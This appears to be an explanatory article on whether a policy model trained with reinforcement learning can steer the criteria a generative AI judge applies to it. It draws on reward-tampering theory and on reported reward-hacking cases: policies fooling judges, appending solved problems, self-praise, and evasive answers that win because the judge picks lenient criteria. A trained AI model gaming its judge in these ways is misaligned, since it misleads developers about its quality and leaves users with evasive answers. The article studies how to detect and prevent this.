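# Can a trained model steer which criteria an AI judge applies to it?

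## What is a generative judge, and where do its criteria come from?

A generative judge, also called a generative reward model, is a language model that evaluates another model's response by writing an assessment and deriving a score or preference from it. Developers use these judges to compare chatbots and to train them with reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses and the judge scores them. The score serves as the reward, and reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to write the kinds of responses that earn high rewards.

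Some tasks don't need a judge, because a short program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Eulogies and career advice can't be checked this way. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that feedback from people or other models is still the main way to train on such tasks. The conventional method is expensive because it needs large amounts of human annotation to train a numerical reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek doesn't use such a reward model for its V4 models on tasks that are hard to verify. It uses a generative judge with rubrics, which are sets of explicit criteria.

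### How scores change a policy

The usual algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and the judge gives each a score $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every response, its distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

An update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, and caps the size of each step. Suppose seven of eight responses get a 6 and one gets a 7. The 7 is about two and a half standard deviations above the average, so the update pushes the policy towards whatever set that response apart. The formula uses only the score, not how the judge arrived at it.

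A policy can therefore raise its reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to track. This is reward hacking, and training scores alone do not reveal it because they rise either way. Researchers look for it with a gold judge, a stronger or independent evaluator that supplies no reward during training and serves as the best available estimate of quality. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to label the examples on which they trained smaller judges. They then used those judges to train policies, and gpt-oss-120b to score the policies on about a thousand prompts not seen in training. When the small judge gave its score without reasoning first, the policy's score from that judge kept rising during training while its score from the gold judge began to fall. A gap like this between the two scores is the usual evidence of reward hacking, but it depends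 on the gold judge being accurate, and some policies in the same experiments learned to fool gpt-oss-120b as well.

### Scalar models, rubrics and self-written criteria

The older kind of reward comes from a scalar reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. Under the common Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends on the difference between their two numbers:

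$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Any standards it learns are stored in its weights, where nobody can read them. *RewardAnything* (2025) attributes many failures on hard comparisons to the way these models infer the reasons behind people's preferences, sometimes wrongly. A policy can exploit such an error, but it cannot influence how the criteria are written because a scalar model never writes any.

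A rubric is a written set of criteria, often with weights, and each criterion is one standard for checking a response. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, add that the criteria should be separable from one another and that different evaluators should get the same result when they check them. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the training of a model that searches the web and writes long cited answers, scores responses in the usual way. Each prompt has its own list of weighted items, and a judge marks each item 0, 0.5 or 1. For a question about drinking alcohol while on an antibiotic, the rubric might ask that the answer name the interaction (weight 3), explain when to call a doctor (weight 2) and stay under 150 words (weight 1). A response with marks of 1, 0.5 and 1 would get 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points out of 6. *DR Tulu*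 argues that concrete items leave less room for the judge's biases and make scores comparable from one run to the next. This argument is about how a judge applies a rubric, and it holds only as far as the rubric itself is sound.

A judge can also write its own criteria as part of its assessment, then grade by them. This saves the labour of preparing a rubric for every prompt and lets the criteria fit the case, but it means the same model decides both what makes a response good and how good the response is. DeepSeek has gone further by using the same model to produce answers and judge them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes having the model comment on its own open-ended answers and taking a vote over several judgments. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy and the judge are one network, and reinforcement learning improves it at both tasks. The company calls the resulting scores highly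 robust but gives no measurement to support the claim. It also doesn't say who writes the rubrics, or whether they are written before or after the response.

### Who writes the criteria, and what the writer has seen

People can write the criteria. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, or almost ten per dialogue. A policy in training cannot change a criterion that a physician settled months earlier. But writing criteria this way is expensive. Liu and colleagues trained their policies on a pool of about 117,000 prompts, which would need more than a million criteria at HealthBench's rate.

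So developers turn to language models, and the criteria depend on what the model is given. Several methods in the survey give it only the user's request and have it break the request down into a checklist. These are called prompt-only criteria. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* builds a judge that derives its criteria from the question before it receives any answer. However, a request for "a poem about autumn" gives the model little to break down, and Chen and colleagues cite work that found open-ended requests lead to rubrics that constrain too little.

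Other methods show the model some responses before it writes criteria. Many compare a response that people preferred with one they rejected and turn the difference into criteria. One method repeats this kind of comparison at every training step, between the current policy's output and a reference model's. Whether the policy influences the criteria depends on whose responses the model sees. The policy has no influence on a fixed rubric derived from an archive of old samples. But if the judge sets its criteria after reading the response it is about to score, the criteria are response-conditioned, and the policy wrote part of the material they came from.

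Finally, a judge may apply criteria without listing them. The ordinary generative judge, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond Length Scaling*, writes a free-form rationale and then a verdict. They used another language model to split such rationales into units, each with a principle (for example "Instruction Adherence"), a judgment on that principle and its own verdict. A rationale typically contained three to five units. When they sampled several rationales for the same pair of responses, they found principles that a single rationale could leave out. The standards thus differ from one reading to the next, even when the instructions stay the same. The second model extracts only the principles that the rationale mentions, which may not be the ones that settled the verdict. Because unlisted standards form while the judge reads the response, the policy's text can influence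 them just as it can influence response-conditioned criteria, although they are harder to inspect.

### DeepSeek-GRM

The clearest example of a judge that reads first and writes its criteria afterwards is DeepSeek-GRM, which researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University introduced in 2025. It is no longer among the strongest: Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 65.2 on five benchmarks for its 16-billion-parameter version, against 79.4 for their own smaller judge. Its developers did, however, write the step at issue down as an equation:

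$$\{p_i\}_{i=1}^{m} \sim p_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}\big)$$

$$R = C \sim r_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}, \{p_i\}_{i=1}^{m}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the user's query, the $y_i$ are the $n$ responses being judged, and the $p_i$ are $m$ principles, DeepSeek's word for criteria. The sign $\sim$ means "sampled from", so a second run on the same input can produce different principles. In the second line, the judge uses the query, the responses and the principles it has just written to produce a critique $C$, which contains a numerical score for each response. Those scores are the reward $R$. The subscript $\theta$ is the same in both lines because one network does both jobs. The bracket in the first line matters most for steering because it includes the responses as well as the query.

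The design grew out of a small preliminary experiment on whether principles help a judge at all. The developers tested GPT-4o on Chat Hard, a set of difficult comparisons from the benchmark RewardBench in which the better response is known. GPT-4o picked the better response in 76.1 percent of cases without principles and in 75.9 percent with principles it had generated itself. The developers then had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for each item and kept the principles whose scores agreed with the known answer. With these filtered principles, accuracy rose to 77.8 percent.

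They concluded that good principles improve a judgment and that a model does not reliably write good ones unaided. The evidence for this is weak. A gain of 1.7 points is small compared with the differences among releases of the same model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists scores of 70.4, 76.1 and 71.3 on Chat Hard for three versions of GPT-4o. The filter also used the test's answer key, so 77.8 indicates what a judge might score if somebody could pick out the right principles for it. There is no answer key for picking them when a policy is trained on open-ended requests.

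DeepSeek-GRM's developers doubted that anyone could prepare effective principles in advance, at the scale they needed, and give them to the judge as a fixed input. They also wanted the principles to adapt to the query and the responses. So they had the judge write the principles as part of its own output, which allows training to change them. When reinforcement learning rewards a correct verdict, it reinforces all the text that led to it, including the principles, so the judge can learn which principles tend to lead to correct verdicts.

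These are two separate choices, and only one of them depends on the judge having read the responses. A developer could train a judge to write better principles from the query alone. Adding the responses lets the judge adapt its principles to them, which is reasonable because a factual slip or an odd reading of the request may call for a criterion that nobody would have thought of beforehand. A later paper, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), divides the work differently. It alternates between training a rubric writer and training a judge, with the accuracy of the final judgment as the goal for both.

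DeepSeek-GRM's own training has two stages. In the first, rejective fine-tuning, the model judges each set of responses several times. The developers discard judgments whose scores contradict the known preference, along with items the model gets right every time, which are too easy to be useful. The model then learns to imitate the remaining judgments, including their format of principles followed by critique and scores. The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, with the judge as the policy being trained. It writes principles and a critique, then receives +1 if its scores rank the known best response first and −1 if they do not. For the 16-billion-parameter version, Zhang and colleagues list 1.2 million examples in the first stage and 237,000 in the second. In use, the judge can evaluate the same responses many times and add up the scores, and a separate meta reward model can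 filter out poor judgments first.

Both stages reward the verdict, and neither checks whether the judge would have written the same principles for a different response to the same query. A judge that adjusts its principles to favour a good response is not penalized as long as that response wins. This may be harmless on ordinary preference data, because the responses come from models that were not learning to score well with this particular judge, as a policy in training is. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses is also a poor guide to what happens when a policy is trained against the judge. Liu and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree on fixed examples but produced very different policies when used for training.

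During such training, the policy writes the answers $y_i$ in the first equation, which are one of the inputs the judge uses to generate its criteria. A better answer can raise the score by meeting the principles more fully, as the developers intend. A different answer might raise it by leading the judge to generate different principles. Can training teach the policy to write answers that lead the judge to generate criteria in its favour?

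## How can a response change the criteria it is judged by?

In the textbook version of rubric-based training, it can't. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the standard reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,s_k(x,y)$$

Here $s_k(x,y)$ is the mark that response $y$ to prompt $x$ earns on criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. The survey treats the list of criteria as a function of the prompt, so every response to a prompt faces the same list and can affect only its own marks. A judge that picks its criteria after reading needs a more general formula, in which the weights depend on the response too:

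$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_k(x,y)\,s_k(x,y), \qquad \sum_k w_k(x,y)=1$$

The sum now includes every criterion the judge might apply, and any criterion the judge leaves out has a weight of zero. Because the weights add up to one, leaving out a criterion makes the others count for more.

Some training set-ups score a response by computing a weighted sum. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested one in which a judge marks each rubric item as met or unmet and a program adds up the results, with a weight of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. In another version, the judge receives the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The weights then depend on how the judge interprets the labels, and they can differ between responses even though the rubric stays the same. The single rating gave better results overall, so developers have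 a reason to choose it.

For judges of that kind, the formula only approximates their behaviour, sometimes poorly. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites measurements of how much of the variance in a judge's overall verdicts can be explained by its scores on separate criteria, allowing for any fixed weights and for interactions between criteria. The scores explained 74 percent of the variance for GPT-4o-mini but only 10 percent for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The rest could come from weights that change with the response, unlisted criteria, or noise.

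### Selection and grading

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are two answers to the same prompt. The difference between their scores splits into two parts:

$$r(b)-r(a)=\underbrace{\sum_k \big[w_k(b)-w_k(a)\big]\,s_k(b)}_{\text{selection effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a)\,\big[s_k(b)-s_k(a)\big]}_{\text{grading effect}}$$

The selection effect is the gain in $b$'s score when the judge uses $b$'s weights instead of $a$'s and keeps $b$'s marks the same. The grading effect is the difference between the two answers' scores when the judge uses $a$'s weights for both.

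Take a tenant who asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit. An honest answer explains the rule correctly, if a little drily. An evasive one sympathises in clear prose and suggests talking things over, but never gets to the rule. With invented marks between 0 and 1, the scores come out as follows:

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Warmth | All four, equal weights | Clarity and warmth only |
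|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.600 |
| Evasive | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.550 | 0.900 |

Under equal fixed weights, the honest answer beats the evasive one, 0.675 to 0.55. The result changes if the judge chooses its criteria after reading each answer. It applies all four to the honest answer, but after reading the evasive one, it concludes that the tenant wanted comfort and applies only clarity and warmth, with a weight of 0.5 each. The evasive answer then scores 0.9 and wins by 0.225. Its grading effect is $0.25\times(-0.6-0.5+0.2+0.4)=-0.125$, because it is the worse answer when both are graded on all four criteria equally. Its selection effect, which comes from the change of criteria, is $-0.05-0.05+0.225+0.225=+0.35$, more than enough to offset that loss.

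The split depends on which answer's weights serve as the baseline. If the baseline for both answers is clarity and warmth alone, the same lead of 0.225 divides into a selection effect of −0.075 and a grading effect of +0.3. Both calculations are correct, but the original fits the question better because it compares the evasive answer's actual score with what the same text would have earned under the full set. In an experiment, prompt-only criteria are a natural baseline because no response has influenced them. Measuring either effect requires scoring the same text again under different criteria, so a score of 0.9 alone is not enough.

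### Why training rewards both alike

Suppose the two answers are in the same GRPO group. With fixed criteria, the average score is 0.6125 and the standard deviation is 0.0625, so the honest answer has an advantage of +1 and the evasive one −1. When the judge picks criteria for each answer, the average is 0.7875 and the standard deviation is 0.1125. The evasive answer then has the advantage of +1 and the honest one −1, so training makes the evasive answer more likely.

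In a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so the update reverses if the evasive answer scores even slightly higher than the honest one. In the example, this happens once the combined weight of accuracy and completeness falls from 50 percent to 32 percent, without the judge dropping any criterion. In a group of eight with a single evasive answer, that answer's advantage changes more, from −2.65 to +2.65.

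The update formula uses only the sum of the +0.35 and the −0.125, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Shan and Shao describe the usual objective as expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. That penalty applies to every departure, whether the reward for it comes from better marks or more lenient criteria.

The policy samples many wordings, some of which happen to draw favourable criteria, and the update makes those wordings more common. This requires no intent to deceive and no knowledge that a judge exists. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* uses the term "principle drift" for the way a judge tends to shift its criteria towards the response. Its lay summary describes the model in training as noticing this loophole and learning to give flashy or evasive answers, though the noticing is figurative.

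### Routes from the response to the criteria

The evasive answer in the example scores higher because the judge drops the criteria that the answer fails. Dropping them can look like good judgment, because a reply that treats the request as a plea for comfort makes a criterion about legal accuracy seem irrelevant.

A judge can also add a criterion that the response already meets. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DeepSeek-GRM, includes a possible example. A user had asked a chatbot for a table of promising cryptocurrencies with live prices, then complained that the prices were wrong. One response admitted that it had no live data and explained how to research coins. The other supplied new prices. After reading both responses, DeepSeek-GRM gave 20 percent of the weight to "Guidance on Analysis Techniques", although the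 user wanted the chatbot to do the analysis, not teach it. The response with the guidance won by 7 to 5, although the benchmark labels the other one as better. Many readers would agree with the judge, and a single case without a comparison run can't establish that the response suggested the criterion.

The weights can change even when the list of criteria doesn't. Liu, Wang and colleagues reviewed ten wrong verdicts from each benchmark and found that the principles were mostly sound but the weights sometimes decided the result. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. When two judges agreed on every attribute they could be compared on (at least twenty), they still chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time. This is larger-scale evidence that weights matter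 independently of marks, but it shows variation between judges, and steering needs one judge's weights to vary between responses. A single set of weights for each judge predicted about 82 percent of that judge's choices, which allows for such variation but doesn't demonstrate it.

A criterion's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. "Accurate" might mean that an answer gives the correct rule, or only that it says nothing false, and an answer that says very little does well on the more lenient reading. If that reading raises the evasive answer's accuracy mark from 0.2 to 0.8, its total under equal weights is 0.70, enough to win. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites findings that language models often rely on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in their instructions. The decomposition is weakest in this case because the change appears in the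 marks and counts as a grading effect, even though the standard itself has changed.

Finally, a response can state requirements of its own, which the judge then mistakes for the user's. It might restate the request in an easier form or mention a constraint nobody set. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports an extreme version that arose in training. In runs without limits on the answer's format, policies learned to append an unrelated, already solved problem. The judge still graded for correctness, but it graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real tasks fell to nearly zero.

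Changing a criterion is different from persuading a judge that a response meets a fixed one. The evasive answer could also win by persuasion. If a confident tone raised its accuracy mark to 0.8, it would score 0.70, the same as under the lenient reading, with no change in what accuracy means. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes policies that learned to satisfy the training judge on prompt-specific rubrics without writing better responses, as measured by a gold judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long self-evaluations that fooled the judge checking the rubric. Fixing the criteria in advance does not prevent this kind of exploitation. The grading effect therefore includes both real improvement and undeserved credit, and separating them requires a more reliable set of marks.

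### One response at a time, or two together

A pointwise judge gives each response its own score, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. The effect of steering depends on whether the responses share one set of criteria. DeepSeek-GRM is pointwise, yet it can read several responses at once and write a single set of principles for all of them. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise prompts a model with the request and the whole set of responses, and asks for one rubric. When responses share criteria, the weights are the same for each response, so the selection effect between them is zero by definition. But a response can still pull the shared criteria towards its own strengths, and the judge then applies those criteria to the other responses too.

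This alters which changes pay off. The table below applies some of them to the tenant's two answers, with equal weights unless stated:

| Change in the criteria | Applied to the evasive answer only (evasive v. honest) | Applied to both answers (evasive v. honest) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 v. 0.675 | 0.550 v. 0.675 |
| Drop accuracy | 0.667 v. 0.675 | 0.667 v. 0.633 |
| Add two criteria that both answers fully meet | 0.700 v. 0.675 | 0.700 v. 0.783 |
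| Cut accuracy and completeness to 30 percent in total | 0.690 v. 0.675 | 0.690 v. 0.645 |

When the judge reads the answers separately, a response wins by adding easy criteria to its list. When the judge reads them together, the added criteria don't change the order, because the rival gets the same marks for them. Removing accuracy from the criteria succeeds when the answers share a list, because the honest answer then loses its best mark. It narrowly fails when the honest answer keeps its own criteria.

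Experiments suggest that irrelevant features sway a judge more when it compares two responses than when it scores each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took responses that a judge had rejected and made them sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Across four open models, the preference flipped in about 35 percent of cases under pairwise judging and 9 percent under absolute scoring. In another test, judges were told to assess only whether a response followed its formatting instructions, yet pairwise judges still tended to favour the altered text. They may have applied an unlisted criterion or misjudged the listed one, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

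Absolute scoring may also owe some of its stability to coarse scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated responses one at a time on a five-point scale. It scored the preferred response strictly higher only 50.1 percent of the time, and ties were common. A judge that ties most responses won't flip many preferences, but in GRPO a small change in score matters most when responses are tied.

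### What training needs in order to find a route

Steering requires criteria that vary with the response. The project page for IP-GRM, the judge from *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, gives the opposite condition as $I(P;R\mid Q)=0$, meaning that given the question $Q$, the response $R$ carries no information about the principles $P$. If that holds, and the judge also weighs and interprets the principles the same way for every response, there is no selection effect. Mutual information above zero isn't enough for steering, since the criteria might change with the response without affecting its score.

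For a policy to benefit, the variation in criteria must also depend predictably on something it can write. Liu, Wang and colleagues show DeepSeek-GRM judging the same two computer programs three times. One run included criteria for loop logic and output format, while the other two included readability and efficiency instead. The scores were 8–8, 9–5 and 10–7, with the better program's score first. These differences came from chance or from the order of the programs, which the researchers reversed for the last two runs. Such variation gives a policy no advantage on average unless some feature of its text shifts the expected criteria in its favour. Theorists of reward learning call a process riggable when an agent's actions can shift the expected reward function.

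Noise slows the discovery of such a feature but doesn't prevent it. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point and the feature adds a fifth of a point, the difference reaches two standard errors with about two hundred responses that have the feature and two hundred that don't. Summing many judgments of each response, as DeepSeek-GRM can, averages out the random variation and leaves the feature's predictable effect, which gives training a cleaner signal.

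Finally, the policy must sometimes produce the feature, because GRPO reinforces only what it has sampled. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) notes in its derivations that the advantage is zero when all the samples in a group agree. It is also zero whenever every response gets the same score. A group therefore has to contain some answers with the feature and some without it. If one answer in a hundred has the feature, about 8 percent of groups of eight include at least one. If one in ten thousand has it, fewer than one group in a thousand does.

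Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how policies discover a flaw in a judge, though the flaw was not in its choice of criteria. They model a judge's score as true quality plus a predictable bias plus noise. To create the bias, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. Six of eight runs ended in reward hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478.

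Hacking began earlier when the feature had accompanied good answers more often in the first 60 steps. On medical prompts, phrases of blessing were about as common in successful answers as in failed ones, and they took hold at step 68. The odds of self-praise appearing were little more than half as high in successful answers as in failed ones, and it took hold only at step 460. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces features that accompany success, so the policy samples them more often and finds the bonus sooner. They attribute the absence of hacking in two runs to the rarity of the feature. The pattern rests on only six onsets in one small model, and a planted bonus that is awarded every time is easier to find than an occasional shift in a judge's criteria. If the explanation is right, warmth and clarity would be among the easier features for training to find, because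 good answers often have them.

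## When does an agent gain by influencing its own reward function?

Researchers studied a general version of this problem before language models commonly graded one another. They considered an agent that learns its reward function, usually from human feedback, while acting to maximise it. Such an agent can get more reward by doing the task better or by influencing the feedback.

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of earning reward without doing the task. Reward gaming exploits a flaw in the reward function without changing it, while reward tampering changes the process that determines the reward. In one form of tampering, feedback tampering, the agent influences the feedback that trains its reward function, for instance by asking its user a leading question. They illustrate this with a small grid where an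 agent can carry rocks and diamonds to a goal area but doesn't know which the user values. The grid also contains an expert, who gives correct feedback, and a fool, who approves of everything. An agent that takes all feedback at face value will usually earn more reward by visiting the fool and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out which learning processes create this kind of incentive.

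### Riggable and uninfluenceable processes

In their model, an agent takes $n$ actions and receives an observation after each one, producing a complete history $h_n = a_1o_1 \dots a_no_n$. The observations come from an environment $\mu$ that the agent doesn't know, and the agent's prior $\xi$ assigns a probability to each candidate environment. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every complete history. A reward-learning process $\rho$ is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for the possible reward functions, $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. This definition is broad enough to include both careful inference from evidence and an agent simply writing down its own reward.

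The agent picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected value:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h_n} P(h_n\mid \pi,\xi)\sum_{R} P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R(h_n)$$

The history $h_n$ appears twice in the inner sum. $R(h_n)$ measures how well the agent did according to the reward function $R$, and $P(R \mid h_n,\rho)$ determines how much weight that reward function gets. The agent's actions affect both terms.

A process is unriggable if no policy can shift the expected reward function. Write $e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$ for the average of the reward functions that the process considers possible after a history. The process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history $h_m$, the following sum is the same for every policy:

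$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

A process for learning the reward function is riggable if its expected answer depends on the agent's policy. If the expected answer does not depend on the policy, the agent cannot push it in a direction of its choice, though it may still find out which reward function is correct.

Uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. It requires a rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments, such that

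$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu} P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

Here the history affects what the agent learns about the reward function only through $P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$, the agent's updated beliefs about which environment it is in. Learning the reward function then means learning facts that the agent's actions cannot change.

### A child choosing a career

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The banker's reward function pays 10 and the doctor's pays 1, because banking rewards are easier to come by. The child asks one parent, and the answer settles the matter. The learning process is the same throughout, yet its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents beforehand:

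| Child's belief | Expected reward, asking mother | Expected reward, asking father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say banker, father will say doctor | 10 | 1 | riggable |

In the first case, the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world that the child can learn by asking either of them. In the third case, the child's choice of which parent to ask determines the career.

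No rule $\eta$ fits the second case, although it looks as harmless as the first. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", this world remains possible and the banker's reward function is certain, so $\eta$ must assign that reward function to this world. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", $\eta$ must assign the doctor's reward function to the same world, and it cannot do both. In this world, the child's choice of which parent to ask determines the career, although the child doesn't know in advance which career each choice leads to.

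### Why unriggable is not enough

An agent can exploit a process of this second kind. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function normally rewards a win by its own side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions while leaving the sides unchanged, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent should nevertheless make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A commenter on Armstrong's blog post *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* suggests a statistical reading that fits this example: an unriggable process has no effect on the reward function on average, and an uninfluenceable one has no effect in any individual case.

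The two conditions are still closely related. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined over a large enough set of environments, with the same observation probabilities and the same expected reward function after every history. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a later post by Armstrong, builds this counterpart for the second career case by adding a ghost that possesses whichever parent the child asks and gives its own opinion. The child sees the same answers with the same probabilities, but the ghost's opinion now determines the answer whichever parent the child asks.

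The equivalence offers limited reassurance, because two processes with the same expected reward functions have the same optimal behaviour. The counterpart of the chess process therefore still rewards swapping and losing. The original process can also become riggable if the child finds the mother's diary and learns that she leans towards banking, because the probabilities then no longer balance. The ghost's diary would not have this effect, because it changes what the child expects from both parents equally.

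### Taking the worse action

Riggable processes have a stranger consequence. In *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an earlier post that uses "biased" for riggable, an agent has two actions, and its choice also selects its reward function. Action $a_0$ selects $R_0$, and action $a_1$ selects $R_1$:

| | Action $a_0$ | Action $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward under $R_0$ | **2** | 3 |
| Reward under $R_1$ | 0 | **1** |

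Action $a_1$ earns one point more than $a_0$ under either reward function. But the agent can only obtain the rewards in bold, so it takes $a_0$ and gets 2 instead of 1. Similarly, in the career example, if asking the mother lowers the reward by one point whatever the career, the child in the third case still asks her, because that gives 9 and asking the father gives 1.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way. They also prove that every riggable process has some relabelling of its reward functions under which the best policy does. However, a particular riggable process may never produce this behaviour with its actual rewards.

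### Asking what would have happened

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under a fixed default policy $\pi_0$, which nobody optimises:

$$P(R\mid \eta_{\pi_0},\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid \pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$$

The paper explains the idea with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can find out what the envelope says but can't change it. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent has an incentive to write the contents itself. It loses that incentive if the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on.

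Armstrong and colleagues tested this construction on a grid of four squares by three. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each turn costs 0.1, and an agent that asks neither parent has an even mixture of the two reward functions. They trained agents by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. The standard agent used the original process. The counterfactual agent had "walk to the mother" as its default policy, so its correct career was whatever the mother would say. The table scores both agents by that standard:

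| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learned to do | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes a trip for an answer that is already certain, because only the visit makes the banker's reward function official. In the second, it avoids asking a question whose answer would lower its reward, and it scores 4.9 by its own mixed reward function. The counterfactual agent leads partly because the scoring treats what the mother says as correct by definition. This matters most in the third row, where the standard agent loses points mainly by following the father when the parents disagree. Everitt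 and Hutter analyse a similar construction and conclude that it removes the incentive to tamper with feedback, though the agent needs a good enough model to predict feedback it never received.

### From agents to judges

These papers deal with reward learning in general, so applying them to generative judges is an inference. The prompt $x$ corresponds to an observation, the response $y$ to an action, and the criteria and weights that the judge applies to the reward function. If the judge writes its criteria after reading the response, their probabilities have the form $P(\text{criteria}\mid x,y)$. The response then influences the criteria, just as the child's question influences the child's career. The process is unriggable if, for a given prompt, the expected weight of each criterion is the same whatever the response contains. The selection effect then averages to zero.

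The two-action table also has a counterpart with an AI judge. Suppose answer A would earn 0.6 for accuracy and 0.9 for clarity, and answer B would earn 0.5 and 0.8. B is worse on both criteria. But if the judge grades A only on accuracy and B only on clarity, B scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6, and training makes answers like B more common. If the judge applied the same criteria and weights to both answers, B would score lower whatever the weights were.

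If the judge writes its criteria from the prompt alone, their distribution becomes $P(\text{criteria}\mid x)$, and the policy's response can't affect them. The counterfactual construction suggests another option, in which the judge writes its criteria after reading a response from a fixed reference model, then applies them to the policy's response. The criteria could then draw on a real attempt at the task without the policy influencing them.

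Writing the criteria from the prompt alone prevents a response from changing the written criteria used to score it. The response can still influence later criteria if developers revise the rubric writer using the policy's outputs, much as *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes models skewing the preference data used to train them. It can also affect how the judge interprets a fixed criterion, since the judge reads the response before applying it.

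A reward function can be bad even if the agent cannot influence it. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, which summarises the paper for a general audience, describes a reward function that counts how often the human teacher smiles. The agent cannot change this function, but it still gains by drugging the teacher. In Everitt and Hutter's terms, holding the criteria fixed addresses tampering but not gaming.

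The chess example has a practical use in checking judges. A style of writing might make a judge drop accuracy as a criterion on factual questions and add it on requests for comfort. If accuracy appeared in half of all evaluations with or without the style, a count over the whole dataset would show no change. But the policy sees the prompt before it answers, so it could use the style on factual questions alone, where the policy may be weak. The formal definition covers this case because it applies after every partial history, including one that contains only the prompt. An experimenter would likewise need to compare criteria prompt by prompt.

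### Where the comparison is loose

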